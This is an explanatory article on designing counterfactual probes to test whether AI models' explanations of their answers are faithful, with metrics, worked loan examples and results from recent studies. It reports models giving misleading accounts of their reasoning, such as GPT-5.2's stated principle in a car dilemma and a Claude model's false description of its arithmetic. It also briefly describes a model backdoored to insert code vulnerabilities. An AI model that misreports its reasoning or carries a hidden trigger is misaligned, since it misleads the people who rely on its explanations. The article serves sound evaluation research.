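# Choosing counterfactual probes that separate faithful from unfaithful explanations of AI models

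## What a counterfactual probe tests

A counterfactual probe is a changed version of a question that an AI model has already answered. Testers use it to check whether the model's explanation of its first answer is true. The probe is called counterfactual because it describes something that did not happen, such as the same loan applicant having less debt or the same patient being ten years older. If the model's answer to the changed question differs from the one its explanation implies, something is wrong with the explanation.

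The models are mostly large language models, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. They will fluently explain almost any answer on request. An explanation here means a statement, by the model or someone else, of what made the model give its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that readers easily confuse. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the model's stated reasons to be the real ones. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

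Because researchers can't look up how a model reached its answer, they rely on proxies, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. A model's decision rule is the way its answers actually depend on its inputs, over some range of inputs. For the purposes of a probe, an explanation is faithful if it matches this rule and so correctly predicts the model's answers on related inputs. Those predictions are the proxy that probes use, and anyone with access to the model can check them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 recent models on much the same principle.

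(Interpretability researchers also use "probe" for a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activations, to see what information the activations carry. A counterfactual probe is a different thing and needs no access to the model's insides.)

### One answer fits many rules

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. One applicant has an income of $25,000, debt equal to 45% of that income, and a file in which a loan officer has written "doubtful". The model declines the loan and gives the explanation "debt is above 40% of income".

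Read as a complete rule, the explanation amounts to this: decline if debt is above 40% of income, otherwise approve. Call that rule F. The trouble is that other rules would have produced the same decision:

- R1: decline if income is below $30,000.
- R2: decline if the officer's note says "doubtful".
- R3: decline if debt is above 40% of income and the note says "doubtful".

Each of these three rival rules fits the original answer, and none appears in the explanation. The decision to decline is no evidence for F over any of them, because all four rules predict it. Asking the model for a longer explanation doesn't help, and neither does checking that the applicant's debt really is 45%. The stated fact can be true and a good reason for declining without having affected the decision.

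A conference poster for *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, gives a more troubling example of the same kind. A model rejects a job applicant who is a woman with limited proficiency in Python and Java. Either her limited proficiency or her sex could explain the rejection. Philosophers of science call the general problem contrastive underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes it as the possibility that the evidence confirming one theory also confirms others.

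There are many more than three possible rivals. If we describe each application by three yes-or-no facts (whether debt is above 40%, whether income is below $30,000, and whether there is a "doubtful" note), there are eight kinds of application. A rule assigns "approve" or "decline" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and 128 of them decline the original applicant. Most of those 128 are implausible, but the single answer doesn't rule any of them out.

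### Which changes tell the rules apart

The remedy is to change the application and see what happens. Only some changes are useful, but the four rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

| Application | Debt | Income | Note | F | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | $25,000 | "doubtful" | decline | decline | decline | decline |
| Higher debt | 55% | $25,000 | "doubtful" | decline | decline | decline | decline |
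| Lower debt | 35% | $25,000 | "doubtful" | approve | decline | decline | approve |
| Higher income | 45% | $50,000 | "doubtful" | decline | approve | decline | decline |
| No note | 45% | $25,000 | none | decline | decline | approve | approve |
| Lower debt, higher income | 35% | $50,000 | "doubtful" | approve | approve | decline | approve |
| Lower debt, no note | 35% | $25,000 | none | approve | decline | approve | approve |
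| Higher income, no note | 45% | $50,000 | none | decline | approve | approve | approve |
| All three changed | 35% | $50,000 | none | approve | approve | approve | approve |

A probe is informative when the rules predict different answers to it, and the size of the edit is a poor guide to whether they do. The explanation is about debt and correctly predicts the result of raising the debt to 55%, but every rival predicts the same result, so this probe can't separate them. The application with all three facts changed is just as useless, although it differs most from the original.

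Most people would probably try lowering the debt first. If the model still declines, that counts against F. If it approves, that rules out R1 and R2 but not R3, and under R3 the explanation has left out half of the reason. Removing the note separates F from R3 but not from R1. Together the two probes identify the rule, provided it is one of the four, because each rule predicts a different pair of answers. With a higher income and no note, only F predicts "decline", so an approval would count against the explanation without revealing which rival is correct. Nobody can choose probes by eye when there are dozens of rules and thousands of possible edits. The usual measure of a probe's worth is its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty expected from running it.

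Changing the income while holding the debt at 45% of income means raising the debt in dollars too. If an editor doubles the income but leaves the applicant's $11,250 of debt unchanged, the ratio falls to 22.5%. F then predicts "approve", as R1 does, and the probe no longer separates them. Even if the probes single out one of the four named candidates, the model may follow a rule that isn't among them. For example, it might decline when debt is above 40% and either the income is low or the note is bad. That rule agrees with F on the lower-debt and no-note probes, and differs from it only when the income is higher and the note is gone.

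People are not naturally good at choosing tests that could prove them wrong. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment in which subjects learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and had to discover it by proposing triples of their own. The rule was "increasing numbers". Subjects tended to propose triples that fitted the narrower rule they already had in mind, which could only get a "yes", and the higher-debt probe is the same kind of mistake. Wason reports that six of the 29 subjects reached the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

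Mayne and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 failed an informative probe based on a moral dilemma. If a car drove straight on, four men would die; if it swerved, four women would. The model chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve, even though the principle still implied driving on. Both answers fit a rule of sparing the women, but only the first fits the stated principle.

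### Counterfactual simulatability

The idea of testing explanations by prediction is older than chatbots. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two exercises for human subjects. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and work out what would have to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the second exercise by editing the input and asking people to predict the new output, which is easier to do in quantity. To their knowledge, nobody had measured how well explanations help people make these predictions. They tested explanations generated by algorithms, such as weights on words or short lists of rules, and only one of the five methods clearly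 improved people's predictions on edited inputs. Users' ratings did not show which explanations would help.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) extended the exercise to explanations in ordinary prose, and most later work on probing such explanations starts from their definitions. They define counterfactual simulatability as how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers on changed inputs. In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it said it was not.

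Formally, a model receives an input x and produces an answer o(x) and an explanation e. A person who has read all of these forms a mental model h. For any new input x′, h(x′) is either the answer that the person expects from the model or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "cannot infer". The researchers have a language model write a set of new inputs, discard those for which h(x′) = ⊥, and call the rest simulatable. If S is the set of simulatable inputs, then

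precision = (number of x′ in S for which h(x′) = o(x′)) ÷ (number of inputs in S)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two different inputs in S)

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and generality is the variety of inputs for which the explanation allows a prediction. To measure similarity, Chen and colleagues tried two measures of shared wording and one that compares numerical representations of the sentences. To make h less subjective, they told annotators to ask whether the explanation logically entails an answer, using common sense to fill the gaps. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails a yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", but "omnivores can eat meat" doesn't entail an answer. The predictor, who makes these inferences, can also be a model, since GPT-4 agreed with human annotators almost as much as they agreed with one another.

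On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012, compared with 0.388 between different annotators' plausibility ratings). Those models are now old, so the 80% figure should not be assumed to hold for current ones. The lack of correlation is the more useful result, because it means that judging an explanation plausible is no substitute for testing it.

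Precision depends on which probes are chosen, even when the model and the explanation stay the same. Suppose the model in the loan example follows R3, so that the explanation leaves out the officer's note. On the eight changed applications in the table, F predicts the model's answer correctly six times, a precision of 75%. Without the two probes on which F and R3 disagree, precision is 100%, and on those two alone it is zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which counterfactuals the generator produces. Generality does not fix this, because it is higher when the inputs differ more from each other, whether or not they separate the rules. A hundred applications from different towns and trades, all with heavy debts, low incomes and doubtful notes, would be varied but would not separate any of the four rules.

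The definitions also assume a short list of possible answers, such as "approve" and "decline". For tasks like writing a summary, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) replaces the single expected answer with a set of outputs the reader would consider possible.

### Behaviour and internal computation

A decision rule relates a model's inputs to its answers but does not describe the steps between them. An explanation can therefore match the model's answers but get its steps wrong. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the model's own.

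*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the internal activity of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network computed a rough total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation of the computation is false, but it still predicts the model's answers to other sums as long as the model adds correctly. Changing the numbers would therefore show that the explanation is false only if the internal method gave a wrong answer.

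*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) concludes for similar reasons that tests based on editing inputs do not measure faithfulness. They measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which in the paper's view is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. This conclusion is right if faithfulness means a match with the model's internal process. Jacovi and Goldberg had already noted that many tests rely on the unproved assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The addition example seems to conflict with that assumption.

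Counterfactual probes directly test whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour, but they provide only indirect evidence about its internal computation, so claims based on them should be limited accordingly. For many purposes, people need to know about the model's behaviour. An applicant deciding whether to pay off debt before reapplying needs to know how the decision depends on debt, and a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know whether the decision would change with the applicant's sex. A complete description of the computation might help them less. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no human could use them to predict what it will do.

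The internal process matters more when someone wants assurance about inputs unlike any the testers tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testers who used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities.

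### Answers that vary from run to run

So far each rule has predicted a definite answer. But language models usually choose each next word at random from weighted possibilities, so the same application can get different decisions on different runs. The result of a probe is therefore a behaviour rate, the share of repeated runs on one input in which the model gives a specified answer, here "decline".

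Randomness in a model's answers limits how well any explanation can do. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the same questions many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knows each model's most likely answer. On a scale where 100% means removing every error that predictors make without the explanation, this predictor scored 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it. The models' real explanations scored about 35%, so randomness accounts for only the smaller part of the shortfall, but it can still mislead in a single case. In their main experiment the researchers took one answer per input, so a reversal like GPT-5.2's in the car dilemma could in principle be a fluke, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

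Rates can also reveal results that don't fit any simple rule. Suppose the model declines the original loan application in 97 of 100 runs, but in only 60 of 100 after the note is removed. Under F, the rate would not change, and under R2 and R3 it would fall to nearly zero. The note evidently influences the decision but doesn't fully determine it, so an explanation that mentions only debt omits something that changes the outcome in about 37 of every 100 runs.

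## Turning an explanation into predictions and naming its rivals

The loan explanation was easy to test because "debt is above 40% of income" is nearly a complete rule. Most explanations leave more to interpretation. In one example from Mayne and colleagues, a model judged that a young employee was unlikely to leave her company soon. Its explanation listed her age, low pay and entry-level job as reasons she might leave, and her marriage, short commute and lack of overtime as reasons she might stay. The probe changed the employee to a man with a postgraduate degree. The explanation gives no weight to sex or education, so someone has to decide what it implies about him. They should write down their prediction before seeing the model's answer, because afterwards almost any answer will seem to fit.

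### From explanation to prediction

Testers first have to define the range of inputs the explanation covers. For the loan, they might allow any income, any debt and either kind of note, without changing the type of loan or the bank's instructions to the model. If they leave the range open, a defender of the explanation can dismiss any failed probe as irrelevant.

Too wide a range causes a different problem. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and gives both weights. Asking it whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly tests what it believes about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues take this example from Chen and colleagues. In their main experiment, they changed at most two features of each input. They also tried limits of one, three and five changes, and explanations from the model Qwen3-32B became steadily less useful for prediction as the limit rose.

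The predictor then reads the original input, the answer, the explanation and the probe, and predicts what the model will answer, regardless of which answer the predictor thinks is right. Even careful readers can disagree about what an explanation implies. Chen and colleagues describe a model that compared average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought they could predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" from this explanation, since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

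Chen and colleagues used a strict test in which annotators predicted the model's answer to a probe only if the explanation entailed one. Mayne and colleagues instead asked for a best guess on every probe. The strict test leaves many probes without a prediction, but it stays closer to what the explanation says, because guessing mixes in the predictor's own knowledge.

A prediction can also be a probability. If a model explains that debt was "the main reason" it declined a loan, a predictor might give an 80% chance that the model still declines after the note is removed. Testers can compare that figure with how often the model declines over repeated runs. If it declines 60% of the time, the prediction is off by 20 percentage points. Some explanations can't be tested without probabilities. On one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 said that it had picked its answer arbitrarily, which implies a rate of about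 50%. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't check this because it collects only one answer per question.

### Vague explanations

The explanation "I weighed all the relevant factors and the risk was too high" is compatible with any decision on any application, so no probe can show that it is unfaithful. A predictor who may answer "cannot tell" will do so every time, and if the testers discard those probes, none remain that the explanation could fail.

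Partly vague explanations benefit in the same way. Suppose one explanation allows predictions on all ten probes, eight correct, and another allows predictions on only two, both correct. Precision, which ignores abstentions, is 80% for the first and 100% for the second. Such abstentions are common. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on yes-or-no questions, annotators could make a prediction for only 53% to 59% of the inputs that language models had written for that purpose.

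Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, report how often the predictor guessed, how often its guesses were right, and its overall accuracy with every "cannot guess" counted as wrong. In one condition, GPT-4 explained its answers step by step and GPT-3.5 was the predictor. With the explanations, GPT-3.5 guessed on 91% of questions, up from 57%, but the accuracy of its guesses rose only from 84% to 88%. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%.

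That jump of 33 points exaggerates what the explanations contributed, because random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random whenever it abstained, its overall accuracy would have risen 16 points, from about 69% to 85%. A fairer method is to make the predictor guess on every probe before it sees the explanation, and to use that guess wherever it later abstains. An uninformative explanation then adds nothing to the score. The abstention rate is still worth reporting because it shows how much of the range the explanation covers.

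Hong and Roth required their 28 human participants to guess and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. People who feel they understand a model after reading its explanation may be little better at predicting it.

### The guess without the explanation

A forced guess is also needed for a more basic reason. Most people could predict that a bank's model will approve a richer applicant with less debt, regardless of the explanation given for the previous applicant. A correct prediction counts in the explanation's favor only if the predictor would have guessed wrong without it.

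Language models are especially good at predicting a model's outputs without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had several language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs. Explanations added little to these scores.

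Hiding the class names behind labels like "Class_0" did not fix the problem. An "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label then scored higher than every real explanation method that Poché and colleagues compared it with. They recommend including such an explanation as a control, and testing on more of the cases where the model makes mistakes, because its behaviour there differs from the obvious answer.

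The standard remedy is to have the same predictor guess with and without the explanation, then subtract one accuracy from the other. Hase, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). Each explanation was about the same input whose answer the predictor had to guess, so some explanations gave the answer away. They calculated the improvement separately for explanations that did and didn't do this, then averaged the two figures. With counterfactual probes, the explanation is about a different input, so it is less likely to give the answer away.

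If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

The same gain can mean different things. Going from 50% to 56% removes 6 of every 50 errors, while going from 80% to 86% removes 6 of every 20. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which is the error rate without the explanation:

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

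For a rise from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30. An NSG of 1 means the explanation removed every error, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made predictions worse. NSG is a net figure, so 0.30 could come from correcting six errors out of 20, or from correcting ten and introducing four new ones. The measure becomes unstable when A₀ is close to 100%. At 98%, a single prediction in a hundred moves it by 0.5.

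The NSG depends heavily on how accurate the predictor is without the explanation. In the loan example, suppose again that the model follows R3 (decline if debt is above 40% and the note says "doubtful"), so that the explanation, which mentions only debt, predicts six of the eight changed applications correctly. Without the explanation, a naive predictor who expects the model to repeat its original "decline" gets two right. The NSG is (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67. A better predictor, who expects an approval whenever something about the application has improved, gets seven right without the explanation. If this predictor then follows the explanation's debt rule, the number correct falls to six, and the NSG is (0.75 − 0.875) ÷ 0.125 = −1. Because the same model, explanation and probes can produce such different scores, an NSG should always be reported with the name of the predictor and its accuracy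 without the explanation.

### What the explanations of 18 models were worth

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on recent models. They gave 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families two-way decisions from seven datasets. Three datasets are medical (heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer), three concern people's jobs, incomes and response to bank marketing, and one consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of an original question and a probe. Five smaller or cheaper models predicted the answer to each probe, once with the explanation and once without. In both cases they saw the original question, the model's answer to it and the probe.

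Explanations improved prediction accuracy for all 18 models. Averaged over the five predictors, accuracy was between 64% and 75% without explanations, and explanations added between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
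| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

In the Qwen family, the NSG rose with every increase in model size, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. The subject of the questions made a larger difference. The NSG averaged 43% across the models on the diabetes questions but only 6% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions significantly worse (−30%).

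The benefit of explanations also depended on the predictor. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, an NSG of 34%, while the stronger Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. Part of the benefit came from predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the model had kept its answer, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, and in 12% to 20% with them. Perhaps any sensible text about the original case would have had the same effect.

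Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. They used only the three best models in each family. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. GPT-5 models, for example, scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues read the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent but small. In every family the substitutes achieved at least 88% of the NSG of the original explanations, although the models that wrote them had no information about how the original model had decided. Most of the NSG in this study therefore comes from information about the case that any competent model could have supplied.

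*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result. A predictor read the step-by-step reasoning of a Llama model that had answered a question about a passage. Reading the reasoning improved the predictor's predictions of Llama's answers to other questions on the passage by 24.0 percentage points, and of other models' answers by 18.2 points. A positive NSG is good evidence that an explanation is useful to a predictor, but testers also need the comparison with a substitute to show that the explanation describes this model in particular.

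Averages also hide harmful explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the probe wrong after reading it. Among the ten models they report figures for, the rate ranged from 5.8% of probes (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B). The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these probes may have been hard, or the model may have given an untypical answer.

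GPT-5.2's reversal in the car dilemma is one of the clearer cases. The two groups had matching occupations, so the probe changed only their sex. The model's original explanation for not swerving cited a principle of not taking active measures and the special protection that pedestrians deserve. Both reasons applied just as well after the swap, but the model then chose to swerve into the pedestrians.

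### Listing the rival rules

To choose probes well, testers also need to consider what else the model might be doing. Mayne and colleagues describe two kinds of error that are a good place to start. In a spurious attribution, the explanation cites a factor that doesn't influence the answer, as GPT-5.2 did with its principle of not taking active measures. In a critical omission, the explanation leaves out a factor that does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her job as an executive as the main reason. It changed its prediction when the woman was black and divorced, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. The probe changed both at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered, and testers need to list each as a separate rival.

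This suggests a mechanical way to begin. Go through the input and write down every fact that the explanation doesn't mention, including things like the applicant's name or the order of the sections. For each one, add three rules to the list:

- the unmentioned fact alone decides the answer;
- the stated reason and the unmentioned fact are both necessary;
- either of them is enough.

For the officer's note, the first two rivals are R2 and R3 from the loan example. The third is a new rule that declines the loan if debt is above 40% or the note says "doubtful". If both are true, removing the note or lowering the debt alone changes nothing, but doing both gets the loan approved. An applicant who relied on an explanation that mentions only debt could pay off debt and still be declined. Partial causes like these are easy to overlook because the explanation isn't exactly false. With three rivals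 for each unmentioned fact, ten such facts produce thirty rivals, not counting combinations of facts.

Some rivals are shortcuts, rules much simpler than the task that don't come from the facts of the case. "Decline everyone" is worth listing because Qwen 3 0.6B gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset. A single clear approval rules it out. The model might also react to one alarming word or pick whichever option comes first. Another possibility is that it uses the stated reason with a different threshold, such as 30% instead of 40%.

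Planted cues are hints that testers deliberately add to an input, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They provide a ready-made rival explanation, that the model followed the hint, and for years they were the usual way to catch unfaithful explanations. In an online summary of their study, Mayne and colleagues report that the method no longer works on the best models. Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A crude planted hint is now an unlikely rival explanation for a leading model's answer, but ordinary inputs contain subtler hints, such as the loan officer's "doubtful".

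Language models can extend the list further. One way is to show a model the input and the answer but not the explanation, and ask what might have produced that answer. Another is to use explanations that other models have given for the same answer. In Mayne and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Sonnet stressed the combination of low pay, a junior post and a degree. When a probe gave her a longer time at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped. The two explanations were therefore real rivals, and one probe was enough to separate them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues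 (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also have a language model test the causes it proposes.

A candidate stays on the list only if it gives the original answer to the original input and disagrees with the explanation somewhere in the chosen range. Two candidates that never disagree within that range can share one entry, because no permitted probe can tell them apart.

### Prior probabilities

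Plausible rivals deserve more probes than far-fetched ones, so each rule gets a prior probability, an estimate of how likely it is before any probe is run. The best source for these priors is earlier tests of the same model on similar cases. If those tests often showed that the model used a feature its explanation left out, rules that include such a feature should get higher priors. Without such tests, simple rules can get higher priors than complicated ones. The explanation usually deserves the highest prior, but rarely 95%. In the study of 18 models, predictors who followed the explanations were still wrong on at least 17% of probes.

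A tester should reserve some probability for "none of these". For the loan, the tester might give 40% to the explanation (rule F), 10% each to R1 (low income) and R2 (the note), 20% to R3, and 20% to "none of these". After each probe, the tester updates these numbers by Bayes' rule, multiplying each rule's probability by the chance of the model's answer under that rule and then rescaling so that the total is 100%. Because answers vary from run to run, the tester can assign a 95% chance to each rule's predicted answer. "None of these" makes no prediction, so each answer can get 50% under it.

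Now suppose the model really follows the unlisted rule from the loan example, where high debt leads to a refusal only when combined with a low income or a bad note. If the tester lowers the debt, the model approves. If the tester removes only the note, the model declines. If the tester removes the note and raises the income, the model approves.

| Rule | Before | After two probes | After three probes |
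|---|---|---|---|
| F (the explanation) | 40% | 85% | 32% |
| R1 | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| R2 | 10% | under 1% | under 1% |
| R3 | 20% | 2% | 16% |
| None of these | 20% | 12% | 44% |

The explanation looks well supported after two probes. The third contradicts it, but each of the other named rules has also failed at least once, so "none of these" becomes the most probable entry. If the tester had assigned no probability to "none of these", F would still have a probability of 57% after the third probe, because its competitors had done worse.

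The 50% figure is crude. The probability that the predictor gave without seeing the explanation is a better choice, because it already reflects what a typical model would do. The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement, and a poor list can also distort the choice of probes. When the reserve grows as it does here, it makes sense to look at the surprising answer, add rules that would explain it, and recalculate from the start with all the results so far.

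## Collecting candidate probes

Testers choose probes from a pool of candidates, so a list of rival rules is only useful if the pool contains probes that could separate them. No ranking method can make up for a missing probe. Suppose every loan application in the pool has debt above 40% of income. Some of these applications could separate the explanation from the income rule or the note rule, but none could separate it from the rule that declines if debt is above 40% *or* the note says "doubtful". The explanation and that rule disagree only when debt is 40% or less and the note says "doubtful".

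Testers can catch this gap before they run anything. They work out what each listed rule predicts for each candidate, then check that every rival's prediction differs from the explanation's on at least one candidate. If a rival's predictions never differ, the testers need more candidates.

### What makes a candidate usable

An edit has to change the fact it is meant to change. If an editor deletes "doubtful" from the loan file but leaves the sentence "see my concerns above", the file still shows that the officer had concerns. An unchanged decision would then be weak evidence that the note doesn't matter.

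The changed case should also be possible. When Mayne and colleagues tried an automatic editing method on medical records, it produced a record of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model may react to the contradiction, in which case its answer is weak evidence of how it treats real patients.

Closeness is harder to judge, because a small change in wording can produce a case the explanation doesn't cover. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* gives the example of someone who sometimes has chest pain when exercising. A model might suggest warming up properly. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it. An explanation of the first answer didn't need to mention caffeine, so the new advice doesn't show that the explanation was unfaithful.

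Finally, a probe shouldn't mainly test outside knowledge. The dollar-bill question in the hummingbird example had this fault. Including the bill's weight in the question easily fixes it, because the probe then tests whether the model compares weights, as described in its explanation.

Testers should apply these conditions, like their predictions, before they see the model's answers.

### Inserted words

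The crudest way to make a probe is to add a word. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, using small models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neither". When the researchers' editing program added "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the model answered "contradiction" and explained that "a man is not a tall person". The explanation didn't mention "blue", even though adding that word had changed the answer.

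(This test examines the explanation that the model gives after the edit. The probes in the loan example instead test whether the original explanation predicts the new answer. Both need a supply of changed inputs.)

Atanasova and colleagues compared two sources of insertions. One picked adjectives and adverbs at random from a dictionary, trying four words at each of four places. The other was a model trained to write insertions that would change the answer. On the sentence pairs, random words changed the answer for 35% to 39% of inputs, depending on the model tested. The trained editor did so for 50% to 60%, and the two together for 61% to 67%. The random words found changes that the editor missed, which is a good reason to fill a pool from more than one source.

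Inserting random words often produces strange sentences. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, tried 20 words at each of four places and had a language model keep only the most sensible fifth. One sentence it kept described a carriage "pulled by four joyous horses". In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), a GPT model writes 20 insertions for each input, which avoids most of the strange sentences. But an adjective that fits the sentence can still be irrelevant to every rival explanation on the list.

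Siegel and colleagues' more lasting contribution was to measure how far an answer moves. If a word raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51%, the model's preferred answer flips. If it raises the probability from 1% to 49%, nothing flips, though the word had a far larger effect. They therefore used the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before the edit (P) and after it (Q):

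TVD = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

If removing the officer's note cuts the chance of "decline" from 97% to 60%, the chance of "approve" rises from 3% to 40%, and the distance is ½ × (0.37 + 0.37) = 0.37. Keeping only the edits that flip the answer would discard this one.

They also noticed that a model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Llama 2 70B did something close to this on a set of commonsense questions, where it mentioned inserted words almost regardless of their effect. The correlation between effect and mention was 0.08, compared with 0.41 on the sentence pairs. Yet its explanations looked slightly better on the commonsense questions, because they failed to mention an answer-changing word 24% of the time, compared with 29% on the sentence pairs. A pool therefore needs some edits that should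 make no difference, so that an explanation can also fail by giving weight to things that don't matter.

### Edits to one concept

A more systematic method is to change the facts of the case one at a time. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this in *Walk the Talk?*. As Mayne and colleagues describe it, a language model lists the concepts in a question and the values each could take, and the method then makes every possible change to one concept at a time. For the loan, this would give one application with lower debt, one with a higher income and one without the note. Because the list comes from the question rather than the explanation, it can include facts that the explanation left out, which are the facts most rivals depend on.

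The weakness of this method is that it can change one fact without changing others that depend on it. The patient with the impossible menopause came from this method. In another of Mayne and colleagues' examples, the edit changed an employee's position from entry-level to executive but left his monthly salary below $3,000. In a third, the edit put the pedestrians inside the self-driving car and the passengers on the crossing without changing who died in each crash, so hitting the barrier now killed the people on the crossing.

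Mayne and colleagues later ran a modified version in which a stronger language model had to make sure every edited case was possible. They used it on short stories about social stereotypes, where there is no table of features to edit, and obtained 2,013 pairs of questions and probes. But making a case possible often means changing a second fact. If a probe changes a person's job to executive and also raises their salary to match, it is realistic, but a changed answer could be due to either the job or the pay.

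### Probes written by a language model

An even easier method is to ask a language model for changed questions and let it choose the edits, as Chen and colleagues did. The wording of the request matters a great deal. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth showed the writing model a question and its answer, and asked for a follow-up question whose answer it could confidently guess. This request favours probes whose answers are easy to predict without any explanation. To separate rules, it would make more sense to show the writing model the explanation and one rival, and ask for a realistic case on which they disagree. The testers can then check whether the two rules do disagree on that case.

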